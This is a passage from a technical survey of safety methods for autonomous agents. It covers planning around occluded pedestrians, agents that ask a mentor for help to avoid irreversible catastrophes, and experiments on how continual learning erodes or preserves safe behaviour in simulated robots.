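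They also tested the planner on a one-tenth-scale robot car, which slowed from about 0.5 to 0.3 m/s before a blind junction and crossed safely. The risk thresholds listed for this robot may be a misprint, because they would make the fallback less cautious than the exploring trajectory.

#### Pedestrians who arrive at random

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, assume that the designer knows how often pedestrians appear and how they move. They simulate many drives from each combination of position and speed, with a car that cruises until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. The share of drives without a collision is the safety probability Ψ. For a permitted risk ε, the controller must keep:

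dΨ/dt ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε))

This condition has the same form as the one for a barrier function, with a probability in place of a distance. Under the theorem, a car that starts with a safety probability of at least 1 − ε and meets the condition at every step always has at least that probability of staying safe over a fixed period ahead. That period is 10 s in the experiments, so risk can still accumulate over a longer drive. The published algorithm is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it applies the condition only once Ψ has fallen to the limit.

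Wang and colleagues tested the controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. A parked truck hid pedestrians who set out at random times and crossed at exactly 1 m/s. Each controller ran 50 times from each of five combinations of starting position and speed. The table shows the results averaged over all five combinations.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a set speed until a pedestrian is visible | 80% | 17.7 s |
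| TransFuser, which learned from an expert driver | 63% | 22.6 s |
| Stop at the junction, then go | 96% | 29.9 s |
| OA-MPC, which plans with reachable sets | 89% | 33.6 s |
| Brake briefly whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 99% | 37.7 s |
| Limit on the safety probability | 99% | 21.6 s |

The new controller had two collisions in 250 runs, well within the permitted risk of 5% or 10%. Braking at any sign of risk was equally safe but took about three-quarters longer. However, this braking rule is crude because it applies the same force for the same time whether the risk is large or tiny.

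OA-MPC is closer to a true worst-case planner, and its assumed top speed for pedestrians was correct. The car still collided in 11% of runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of the car's motion. If the car takes longer to stop than the planner expects, it can hit a pedestrian even when the planner has allowed for one.

#### Obstacles that can move in any direction

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter that can work with any planner and assumes only that hidden obstacles stay below a known speed. The filter draws a polygon around each hidden area and moves the edges outwards at that speed. It then simulates a backup manoeuvre that steers the robot away from these areas, and changes the planner's command as little as possible to keep that manoeuvre safe.

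They prove that the filter always has a solution and that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle whose motion the polygons cover. The proof requires the robot to still have a safe backup manoeuvre each time a new observation changes the hidden areas. This might not hold if a passing obstacle suddenly blocks the view of an area close to the robot. The proof also requires checking every moment of the backup manoeuvre, but the software checks only a sample of them.

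The simulations used small robots with a top speed of 1 m/s in a square 30 m across, with up to 50 moving obstacles. At the highest densities, a robot that steers like a wheeled vehicle completed its route in 86% of trials, and one with limited acceleration in 70%. In the other trials, the robot collided or the filter found no permitted command. The theorem rules out both outcomes for hidden obstacles, so in those trials either one of its conditions failed or a visible obstacle was involved.

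Among controllers that strictly enforced all their constraints, the filter had the highest success rate at every density. The comparison included the planner by Zheng and colleagues, which assumes that obstacles keep to lanes, although these obstacles did not. The filter needed less than 5 milliseconds per decision, while the planners that predict hidden obstacles needed between 7 and 187 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues do not report travel times, so it is unclear how much the robots slowed down to stay safe.

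In a test with real robots, one robot approached a blind crossing while another approached from behind a wall. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the first robot reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before detecting the other robot, then reached its goal.

### How fast a hidden person might move

The main objection to full worst-case planning is that it can stop traffic. Wang and colleagues note that a car required to take zero risk might be unable to move until it had seen all of a hidden area.

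Suppose a car 4.5 m long passes the van at 6 m/s, with the same brakes and reaction time as before. If a person comes into view when the front of the car is at least 6 m away, the car can stop. If they appear later, the car must get completely past before they reach its path, which takes up to (6 + 4.5)/6 = 1.75 s. The car can therefore pass safely only if nobody can reach its path from the hidden area in less than 1.75 s.

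The gap between the hidden area and the side of the car must be at least 1.75 m for a person walking at 1 m/s and 5.25 m for a child running at 3 m/s. The larger gap is wider than the 3.75 m lanes in Zheng and colleagues' simulation. Driving more slowly does not solve the problem, because a slower car takes longer to get past. At any constant speed, the car needs at least 1.7 s.

Designers can let the car move again by assuming that hidden people walk, or that hidden drivers obey traffic rules. The safety proof is then still correct, but it covers only people who behave as assumed. Suppose a designer assumes that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 1 m/s, and lets the car pass at 6 m/s with a gap of 1.75 m. A child who runs out at 3 m/s crosses the gap in 0.58 s. If the front of the car is 3.5 m away when the child appears, the car and the child arrive at the same moment, after the car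 has braked for less than a tenth of a second.

None of the four papers bases its assumed top speed for hidden road users on measurements of real ones, and this matters more than the choice of planning method. A limit of 1 m/s is too low for a street where children play, whichever planner uses it. With good measurements, a designer could set a higher limit and account separately for the few people who exceed it. If 2% of vans hide someone who is about to step out, and one in 1,000 of those people moves faster than the limit, the guarantee does not apply at two vans in 100,000. The designer can then judge whether that is acceptable, which is easier than showing that nobody ever exceeds the limit.

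Moving the car sideways, away from the van, can also reduce the conflict, because it widens the gap and gives the sensors a better view behind the van. Zheng and colleagues decided against this at junctions because expert drivers usually keep to their path and adjust their speed instead. On a narrow street, moving sideways could also put the car in the way of oncoming traffic.

### What a simulated junction cannot show

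Like the shield tests, these simulations cannot show that real people stay within the assumed limits. For instance, Wang and colleagues used the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals to calculate the safety probability and to test the controller. A more demanding test would have pedestrians run while the controller expected them to walk. None of the four papers reports a test in which hidden road users exceed the speed the planner assumes.

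The simulations in all four papers also make detection too easy, because the controller detects every road user in view. A real camera may miss a child whose head is just visible above a parked car. The planner would then remove that position from its hidden set, although the child is still there, and might speed up. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a narrow strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would help with errors near the boundary but not with a child the camera misses in plain view.

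The simulation of the hill crest also places all other traffic ahead of the car, so the filter's sudden braking can't cause a rear-end collision. On a real road, a driver close behind might run into the car.

Wang and colleagues' controller had two collisions in 250 runs, so its true collision rate could be as high as about 2.5% per run. Because every run included a series of pedestrians coming out from behind the truck, the risk at an ordinary parked truck would be much lower.

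## Asking for help with dangers missing from the model

If a danger such as a van's failing handbrake is missing from an agent's model, the agent cannot calculate which of its actions would be ruinous. It can't find out by trying them, because the first wrong attempt may kill someone. The remaining option is to ask someone who knows about the danger.

### Why trial and error fails

Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. The standard guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. An agent that loses 1,000 units over a million rounds does well by this measure, which is acceptable if each unit is a late delivery but not if each is a collision.

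Algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this requires every mistake to be recoverable. Some proofs assume that no action has permanent effects, and others assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which beforehand, so it has to guess. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, guessing loses half the possible reward on average, no matter how long the agent keeps learning.

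### A limited number of questions

In the problem that Plaut, Zhu and Russell define, the agent observes a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor shows the agent what to do in that situation. Each action has a payoff μ, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of these payoffs, so regret is a difference between two products:

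regret = Πₜ μₜ(mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(agent's action)

If the mentor would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster for the whole run and the agent has a 97% chance, the regret is 0.029. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some link between situations. The assumption of local generalisation provides it. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′:

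|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as advice about the present one. The constant L limits how quickly that safety decreases as the situations become less similar.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds tending to zero has a worst-case expected regret that tends to 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, an agent on a long run is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

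The proof constructs a world in which each answer helps only with nearby situations. Suppose that each situation is a number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely, that L is 1, and that the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk. The other is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk reaches 1 in 20,000. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about its neighbours.

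Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Wrong guesses carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so the agent's chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, the sections would be so narrow that local generalisation would keep the risk of a wrong action tiny, and an agent that always guessed would have an 88% chance of surviving.

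The theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible worlds, so any positive result has to assume that the mentor's behaviour follows some learnable pattern. It does not show that every agent with a mentor will fail, because few real tasks have a correct action that changes at random across thousands of neighbouring situations.

### When asking works

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple in one of two senses.

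The policy class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. For example, the rule "stop if the gap is narrower than c metres", where the agent does not know c, has a VC dimension of 1 because no value of c makes a vehicle stop at a wide gap and drive through a narrower one. The situations must also be spread out, with no region more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw.

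If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. This condition is much stricter, and the gap rule fails it if widths can take any value, because the adversary can keep choosing widths that the previous answers have not settled.

Under either condition, the following algorithm works:

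1. The agent gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class.
2. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and considers the action that this policy proposes.
4. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that action. If even this one is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
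5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how dangerous each one can be. Whenever the agent acts wrongly without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, so the mistake adds a risk of at most L times the threshold.

The theorem guarantees that both the expected regret and the share of rounds with a question tend to zero as the planned length of the run, T, grows. Regret is the total excess chance of catastrophe over the run, not an average per round. It can shrink with T because the designer sets a stricter threshold for a longer run. The risk still accumulates within a single run, and the total number of questions grows with T.

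### When actions have lasting effects

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which situations they meet next. The agent cannot leave some situations, and nobody resets it. Regret now compares the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. An agent in Hell accumulates regret for every later round that the mentor would have spent in Heaven.

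Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's excess risk in the earlier problem, summed over all rounds, is at most R, then its loss of reward in this problem is at most (T + 1)R. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero whenever R does. The algorithm is essentially the same as before, but local generalisation must now also hold for the probabilities of moving from one situation to another.

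Their example of local generalisation is a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they match in density and location, so a doctor's advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description based on size alone would violate local generalisation, and a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

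A better description may not be available when a parked van blocks the view. Suppose a mentor on the pavement can see that nobody is behind the first van and tells the vehicle to drive on. The next van produces identical sensor readings but hides a child. The distance between the two situations is zero, so the assumption would require the advice to be equally safe in both, whatever L is. The vehicle treats the second van as familiar and doesn't ask for help. A stricter threshold would not help, because no threshold can separate identical readings.

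The 2025 theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the agent observes the whole state. It also assumes the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

A designer could instead treat the child as an average risk across all vans that look alike. This is consistent with the theory if the mentor also decides from appearance alone, but then the mentor hits children as often as an agent that copies it, so the agent's regret would be zero.

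### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to a huge class of world models, which may depend on the entire history. The agent collects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It does not need a measure of similarity or full observation.

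This pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it also needs a mentor. In each round, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It hands control to the mentor if the result beats its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, meaning that every policy looks ruinous in at least one plausible model.

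The safety proof uses pairs of models. Take any event E that has never happened, such as driving beside a van parked on a steep hill. For the true model of the world, the class contains a twin that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before E can distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to include the twin, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or hands over to the mentor. If w is the true model's initial weight:

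Pr(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

For example, if w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure within 1% requires a β of 99.9999%.

The designer never has to name or describe E. The agent's model includes the hazard even though the designer's list does not, because the class contains almost every world that a computer could simulate. However, nobody can carry out the calculation for a class that large.

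The theorem is also limited against hidden hazards because Cohen and Hutter define an event by the agent's history and its next action. "Passing a van with a child behind it" is not such an event if nothing in the readings depends on the child. "Passing a van without a clear view behind it" is one, but the theorem covers only events without precedent, so the protection ends once the mentor has done it. A mentor would probably have done so already, since most drivers pass vans every day.

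#### Later versions

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the set of worst-case models with a simpler device. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes rewards could fall as low as some large negative number. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme that might bring a large loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below.

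Suppose the lowest reward is −100 and the agent otherwise expects 1 per round. It will hand over if it sees at least about a 2% chance that its reward will fall to −100 permanently. It becomes cautious at much lower risks. If a safe routine earns 0.9, the agent tries a new scheme worth 1 only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.1%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses plausible theories to check individual actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the largest value of this expression over all theories:

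(theory's present probability × chance of harm under that theory) / (δ × true theory's initial probability)

Suppose δ is 5% and the true theory started with a probability of 10%. If the largest value comes from a theory whose probability has fallen to 0.01% but which predicts harm with certainty, the limit is 2%. The designer has to guess the true theory's initial probability, and too high a guess makes the limit too low.

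All these methods describe an ideal reasoner, which a working system would have to approximate. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows how much a small average prediction error can grow. Suppose an agent uses an action 1,000 times as often as the training data did, in a kind of world that made up 1% of the training mix. In the worst case, the error there can be about 100,000 times the average. Planning makes this more likely, because a planner tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates. Suwandi derives a more cautious handover threshold that never misses a handover the ideal agent would make. But a counterexample shows that matching the ideal agent's handovers does not guarantee avoiding the events it avoids.

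### When the mentor is blind, slow or wrong

Both approaches measure the agent against its mentor, so neither protects it from a danger that the mentor misses. For example, a remote operator who sees only a vehicle's camera images cannot warn it about anything those images don't show. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

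Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and intervenes may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never produce that sequence. In their design and in Plaut's, the mentor demonstrates an action instead of judging the agent's plan. The mentor can then avoid a danger without recognising it, just as a driver can avoid a steep street out of habit without knowing that the handbrake is about to fail.

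The mentor must also answer before the situation changes, since the proofs assume the answer arrives within the round. If an operator takes three seconds to reply, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 25 m in that time, but it needs only about 10 m to stop. It should therefore slow down while it waits, so it already needs a safe fallback for the situation it is asking about.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has such a fallback but no mentor. In each round, it either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1, but losses can be arbitrarily large. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent can therefore explore near familiar situations, where mistakes do little harm.

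They prove that this caution is necessary, because an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss tends to zero, because an agent learns nothing when it abstains. The model assumes that abstaining is safe, which is reasonable for a parked robot but not for a car that stops in a motorway lane.

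A mentor's error can affect the agent's later actions. In Plaut's algorithm, one wrong answer stays in memory and permits the same action in similar situations. The theorem assumes a mentor with a fixed policy, so it does not cover a tired operator who occasionally gives a wrong answer. In Cohen and Hutter's design, once the mentor has caused an event, the agent is no longer protected against repeating it.

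### The first thousand steps

A guarantee that holds as T tends to infinity may provide very little over a short run. For the 2025 algorithm, the formulas are explicit enough to check. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With the recommended settings, the agent asks in at least this share of rounds on average:

T^(−1/(2n+2))

The same expression is also the proven upper limit on the agent's excess chance of catastrophe over the whole run when L is 1, there are two possible actions, and the policy class has Littlestone dimension 1.

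| Dimensions | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 56% | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 73% | 53% | 10²² |

With one dimension and 1,000 rounds, the agent makes at most 5.6 mistakes on average, each adding at most 3.2 percentage points of risk. With ten dimensions, far fewer than a camera image has, it asks in at least 73% of rounds, and the theorem still allows an excess risk of 73%. These are worst-case limits, so the actual risk could be far lower, but a designer could not cite the theorem as evidence that the first 1,000 rounds are safe.

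The Bayesian results are no more helpful over short periods. Cohen and Hutter give no rate at which their agent catches up with the mentor. Their safety limit applies from the first step, but it depends on the unknown weights c and w. Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate for performance. With a lowest reward of −100 and a discount factor of 0.9, just one term of their limit on the total squared shortfall after 1,000 steps is about 122 million, although that total cannot exceed 1,000. At that point, their agent has a 10% chance at each step of starting a period under the mentor, and each period lasts about 11 or 12 steps. The mentor would therefore be in control more than half the time, even if the agent never handed over control for any other reason.

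A designer can shorten this phase by collecting the mentor's decisions before the agent starts to act. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with these examples would greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long period first would raise the weight w of the true model, which strengthens their guarantee from the agent's first independent step.

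## Simulation experiments on agents that keep learning

Agents that store a mentor's answers become safer with experience because they never lose an answer. Most learning controllers keep no such record. A neural network holds everything it has learned in a single set of weights, which further training changes, so more experience can make such a controller safer or more dangerous. Researchers have studied which happens by training simulated robots whose bodies or tasks change during training.

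### How new training erases caution

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour, happens because training adjusts each weight to improve the current results. For example, the delivery vehicle might spend a winter training on roads without parked vans. Some of the weights that slow it beside a van may also slow it on an empty road, where caution only wastes time, so training would reduce them.

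The loss is hard to notice in advance, because the vehicle's results improve all winter and no van appears that would reveal it.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most on an earlier task. If L_B is the loss on the new task, the network minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

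Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier of the same name.

Fᵢ measures how strongly weight i influences the network's behaviour on the old task, so a weight with an F near zero can change with little effect on that behaviour. To estimate Fᵢ, the designer runs the trained policy on the old task and records its actions. For each action, the designer calculates how fast the logarithm of the action's probability changes as weight i changes, and squares the result. The estimate is the average of these squares over all the actions.

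Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with F₁ = 4, F₂ = 0.8 and λ = 1. The new task requires the weights to add up to 4, and its loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)².

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | New-task loss | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After training without EWC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| After training with EWC | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

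Ordinary training changes both weights equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) changes the second weight five times as much as the first, because the first matters five times as much to the old task. With EWC, the network learns most of the new task and loses much less performance on the old one than it would with ordinary training.

This works because most of the change can be made to the second weight. If the new task depended only on the first weight and needed it to equal 3, EWC would leave that weight at 1.67. The new-task loss would be 1.78 and the penalty 0.89, so the network would do neither task well.

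F measures how much a weight influences behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is safe, so EWC preserves reckless behaviour as well as cautious behaviour. F also depends on which situations the designer samples. If a weight matters only beside parked vans, and vans appear in one sampled step out of 1,000, its average F is a thousandth of its value beside a van. EWC may therefore do little to preserve caution about rare hazards.

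### Robots that lose and regain their legs

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) tested EWC on two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six motors, and Ant has four legs and eight motors. Each robot earns more reward the farther it runs, but must stay below a speed limit of 3.2 m/s for HalfCheetah and 2.6 m/s for Ant.

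Training lasted 8 million steps. Every million steps, the robot's body changed in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. (Ant lost both back legs or both front legs.) The researchers chose drastic damage because a robot could learn a single policy that coped with milder changes, such as a different mass or friction.

They compared three methods:

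- **Constrained policy optimisation (CPO)** limits the expected safety cost at each update, but has no mechanism for remembering earlier tasks.
- **PPO with EWC** adds the EWC penalty to PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises reward and ignores safety costs.
- **Safe EWC** is the same as PPO with EWC, except that it subtracts 5 from the reward for every step above the speed limit.

HalfCheetah's reward at each step is roughly its speed in metres per second, so even with the deduction of 5, breaking the speed limit would bring more reward than obeying it if the robot could run faster than about 8.2 m/s.

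The table gives averages over five runs. "Reward lost" is the percentage drop from the robot's last reward in a condition to its first reward when that condition returned. A negative figure means the robot earned more when the condition returned, and a figure above 100% means its reward fell below zero.

| Robot | Reward lost: CPO | PPO with EWC | Safe EWC | Safety cost: CPO | PPO with EWC | Safe EWC |
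|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, intact | 47% | 26% | 20% | 787 | 25,044 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah, no back leg | 68% | 72% | 62% | 386 | 1,074 | 396 |
| HalfCheetah, no front leg | 108% | 31% | 36% | 630 | 707 | 17 |
| Ant, intact | 15% | −402% | −507% | 874 | 11,543 | 323 |
| Ant, no back legs | 51% | −7% | −17% | 914 | 2,551 | 218 |
| Ant, no front legs | 44% | 21% | 32% | 872 | 6,847 | 305 |

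CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC in five of the six conditions, but PPO with EWC broke the speed limit far more, and its cost on the intact HalfCheetah was 32 times that of CPO. Safe EWC forgot less than CPO in every condition, and its cost was lower or about the same. However, it was slower than PPO with EWC. On the intact HalfCheetah, its final reward was 2,693, compared with 4,690 for PPO with EWC and 2,034 for CPO.

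The agents that ignored safety became more dangerous with experience. Ant learned slowly under PPO with EWC, and for the first few million steps it could not run fast enough to break the limit often. Its violations increased as its running improved. Under Safe EWC, HalfCheetah with an intact body at first had more violations than under CPO, but by its fourth intact period it had fewer. This is the study's best evidence that an agent can retain caution and build on it. The very low number of violations without a front leg is weaker evidence, because Coursey and colleagues attribute it to slower running.

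The forgetting figures measure how much reward a method lost, not how much less safely it behaved. CPO learned Ant much faster than the other methods, so it had more reward to lose at each change. The gains of 402% and 507% come from robots that had barely learned to walk before the first change. The cost totals are useful for comparing methods, but they are probably not counts of individual steps. If they were, HalfCheetah's total of 25,044 in a million steps would mean that it stayed within the speed limit 97% of the time, yet its final reward implies an average speed well above the limit.

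The main comparison also did not include PPO without EWC, so it could not show how much of the difference from CPO was due to EWC.

### Eight methods on three tasks

In April 2026, Coursey and colleagues published a larger study that included ordinary PPO. They added PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, which adjust a penalty on safety cost during training, and experience replay, which mixes stored data from earlier tasks into each update.

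The other new method, Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC), changes F instead of the reward. It divides each recorded action's contribution to F by one plus that action's safety cost. Later training can therefore more easily change the weights responsible for unsafe actions.

Besides the two running robots, the study used a robot arm that must close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence once. Each task lasts 2 million steps. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its goal, and the safety cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if the mug is lying on the table.

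The table gives averages over five runs and all conditions. Forgetting is now the drop in performance as a share of what the agent had learned, so 0.25 means it lost a quarter of its improvement.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
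| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | ran out of memory | | |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

On HalfCheetah, plain PPO forgot no more than PPO with EWC. PPO with EWC lost more reward than plain PPO in two of the three conditions. The advantage over CPO in the 2025 study may therefore have come largely from using PPO. On the arm, however, EWC reduced forgetting from 0.440 to 0.366.

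The safety results on Ant were similar. Safe EWC had the lowest cost, at 312, compared with 886 for CPO and about 11,000 for the two EWC methods without a reward penalty. The two papers report identical CPO results on Ant, so these are not an independent replication.

#### Why CF-EWC did not improve safety

CF-EWC had almost the same cost as ordinary EWC. This may be partly because a violation has a cost of 1 on the running robots, so CF-EWC's formula only halves the contribution of an unsafe action. If the robot broke the speed limit at every recorded step, this would halve every F, which is the same as running ordinary EWC with half the λ.

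CF-EWC makes unsafe weights easier to change, but the reward still favours speed, so nothing in training pushes them in a safer direction. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget unsafe behaviour is not enough to make it safe.

#### Safety by doing very little

Safe EWC forgot little on the arm, but it had learned little. It pushed the button in 39% of attempts, closed the tap in 3% and never succeeded with the drawer. The researchers used the same penalty weight of 5 as for the running robots, although the costs are on different scales. A step above the speed limit reduces the reward by 5, whereas a mug lying on the table reduces it by 450 at every step. The arm can avoid that penalty by staying away from the mug, even if it never reaches its goal.

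CPO succeeded much more often, but its safety cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button. It jumped again when the button task returned, although the mug and the rule about it had not changed. Coursey and colleagues interpret these jumps as forgetting of the safety constraint. Another possible cause is that a new goal sends the arm along an unfamiliar path past the mug. Safe EWC's cost did not jump, but an arm that rarely completes its task also has fewer chances to knock the mug over.

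The researchers also tried adding the safety penalty to the network's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results on HalfCheetah matched those of PPO with EWC in every digit, including the standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a more likely explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number that does not depend on the weights, so adding it to the loss has no effect on training.

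The paper concludes that existing methods do not solve the joint problem of performing well, remembering and staying safe. It recommends methods that explicitly retain safety constraints, since protecting reward does not reliably protect them. EWC also adds another penalty after each task, which leaves the network less freedom to learn the next one. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats how fast an agent can adapt as a safety limit in its own right and notes that this speed can decline over time.

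### A table of mistakes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, stored a record of an agent's catastrophic mistakes outside its neural network. Whenever the agent makes such a mistake, their method adds the state and the action to a table, and a shield then prevents the agent from taking that action in that state again. Further training cannot erase the table, and designers can copy it to every agent in a fleet.

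Shields computed in advance need a model of the danger. This one needs no model, but it fills its table through accidents, so each entry costs the fleet at least one catastrophe. The method also depends on three assumptions:

- The environment has discrete states, because an agent in a continuous world almost never returns to exactly the same state.
- The common mistakes fit in memory.
- Something tells the agent which action was the mistake.

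Shperberg and colleagues tested the method, ShieldPPO, in a small grid world. The agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 if it steps in lava, so a 1% chance of stepping in lava is enough to cancel the reward for reaching the goal. About 94% of episodes have no lava, and the rest each have one of about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava arrangements.

ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best route. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still, as did WCSAC, an algorithm designed to avoid rare large losses. Only WCSAC made mistakes at a lower rate than ShieldPPO. In a second test, ten agents that shared one table learned the best route about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables.

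An agent that never repeats a mistake can still make many different ones. Shperberg and colleagues designed the grid so that what an agent learned about one arrangement of lava did not apply to another. The table therefore gives no protection against arrangements that no agent has met. A learned shield could generalise to similar states, but it could also block safe actions or let an agent repeat an old mistake.

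### Tracing harm to its cause

The third assumption hides a difficult problem, because the fatal choice may come long before the harm. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states:

s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

The agent has two actions in each state, and both lead to the next state in the chain. The last state, sₙ, is harmful. Once the agent enters s₁, it cannot prevent the harm.

Suppose an investigator blames the last action and adds it to the table. Next time, the agent takes the other action in sₙ₋₁ and still reaches sₙ. After this second accident, the table forbids both actions in sₙ₋₁, so the agent falls back on a default action and has a third accident. The useful entry is the action that led into s₁, because none of the n − 1 actions the agent takes between s₁ and the harm makes any difference.

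For example, a vehicle might turn down an icy hill and slide for ten seconds before it hits a wall. If its controller acts ten times a second, about 100 actions separate the mistake from the collision.

Shperberg and colleagues suggest two ways to find the cause of harm. A simulator could run the episode backwards to the action after which the harm was unavoidable. If accidents are rare enough, experts could investigate each one, as they do for aircraft. Both methods are harder to apply when an action causes harm only occasionally. In the street example, driving past a van is harmless for 98% of vans, so a single collision does not show whether the fault lay in that action or in an earlier one, such as choosing a street full of parked vans.

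### States the agent cannot tell apart

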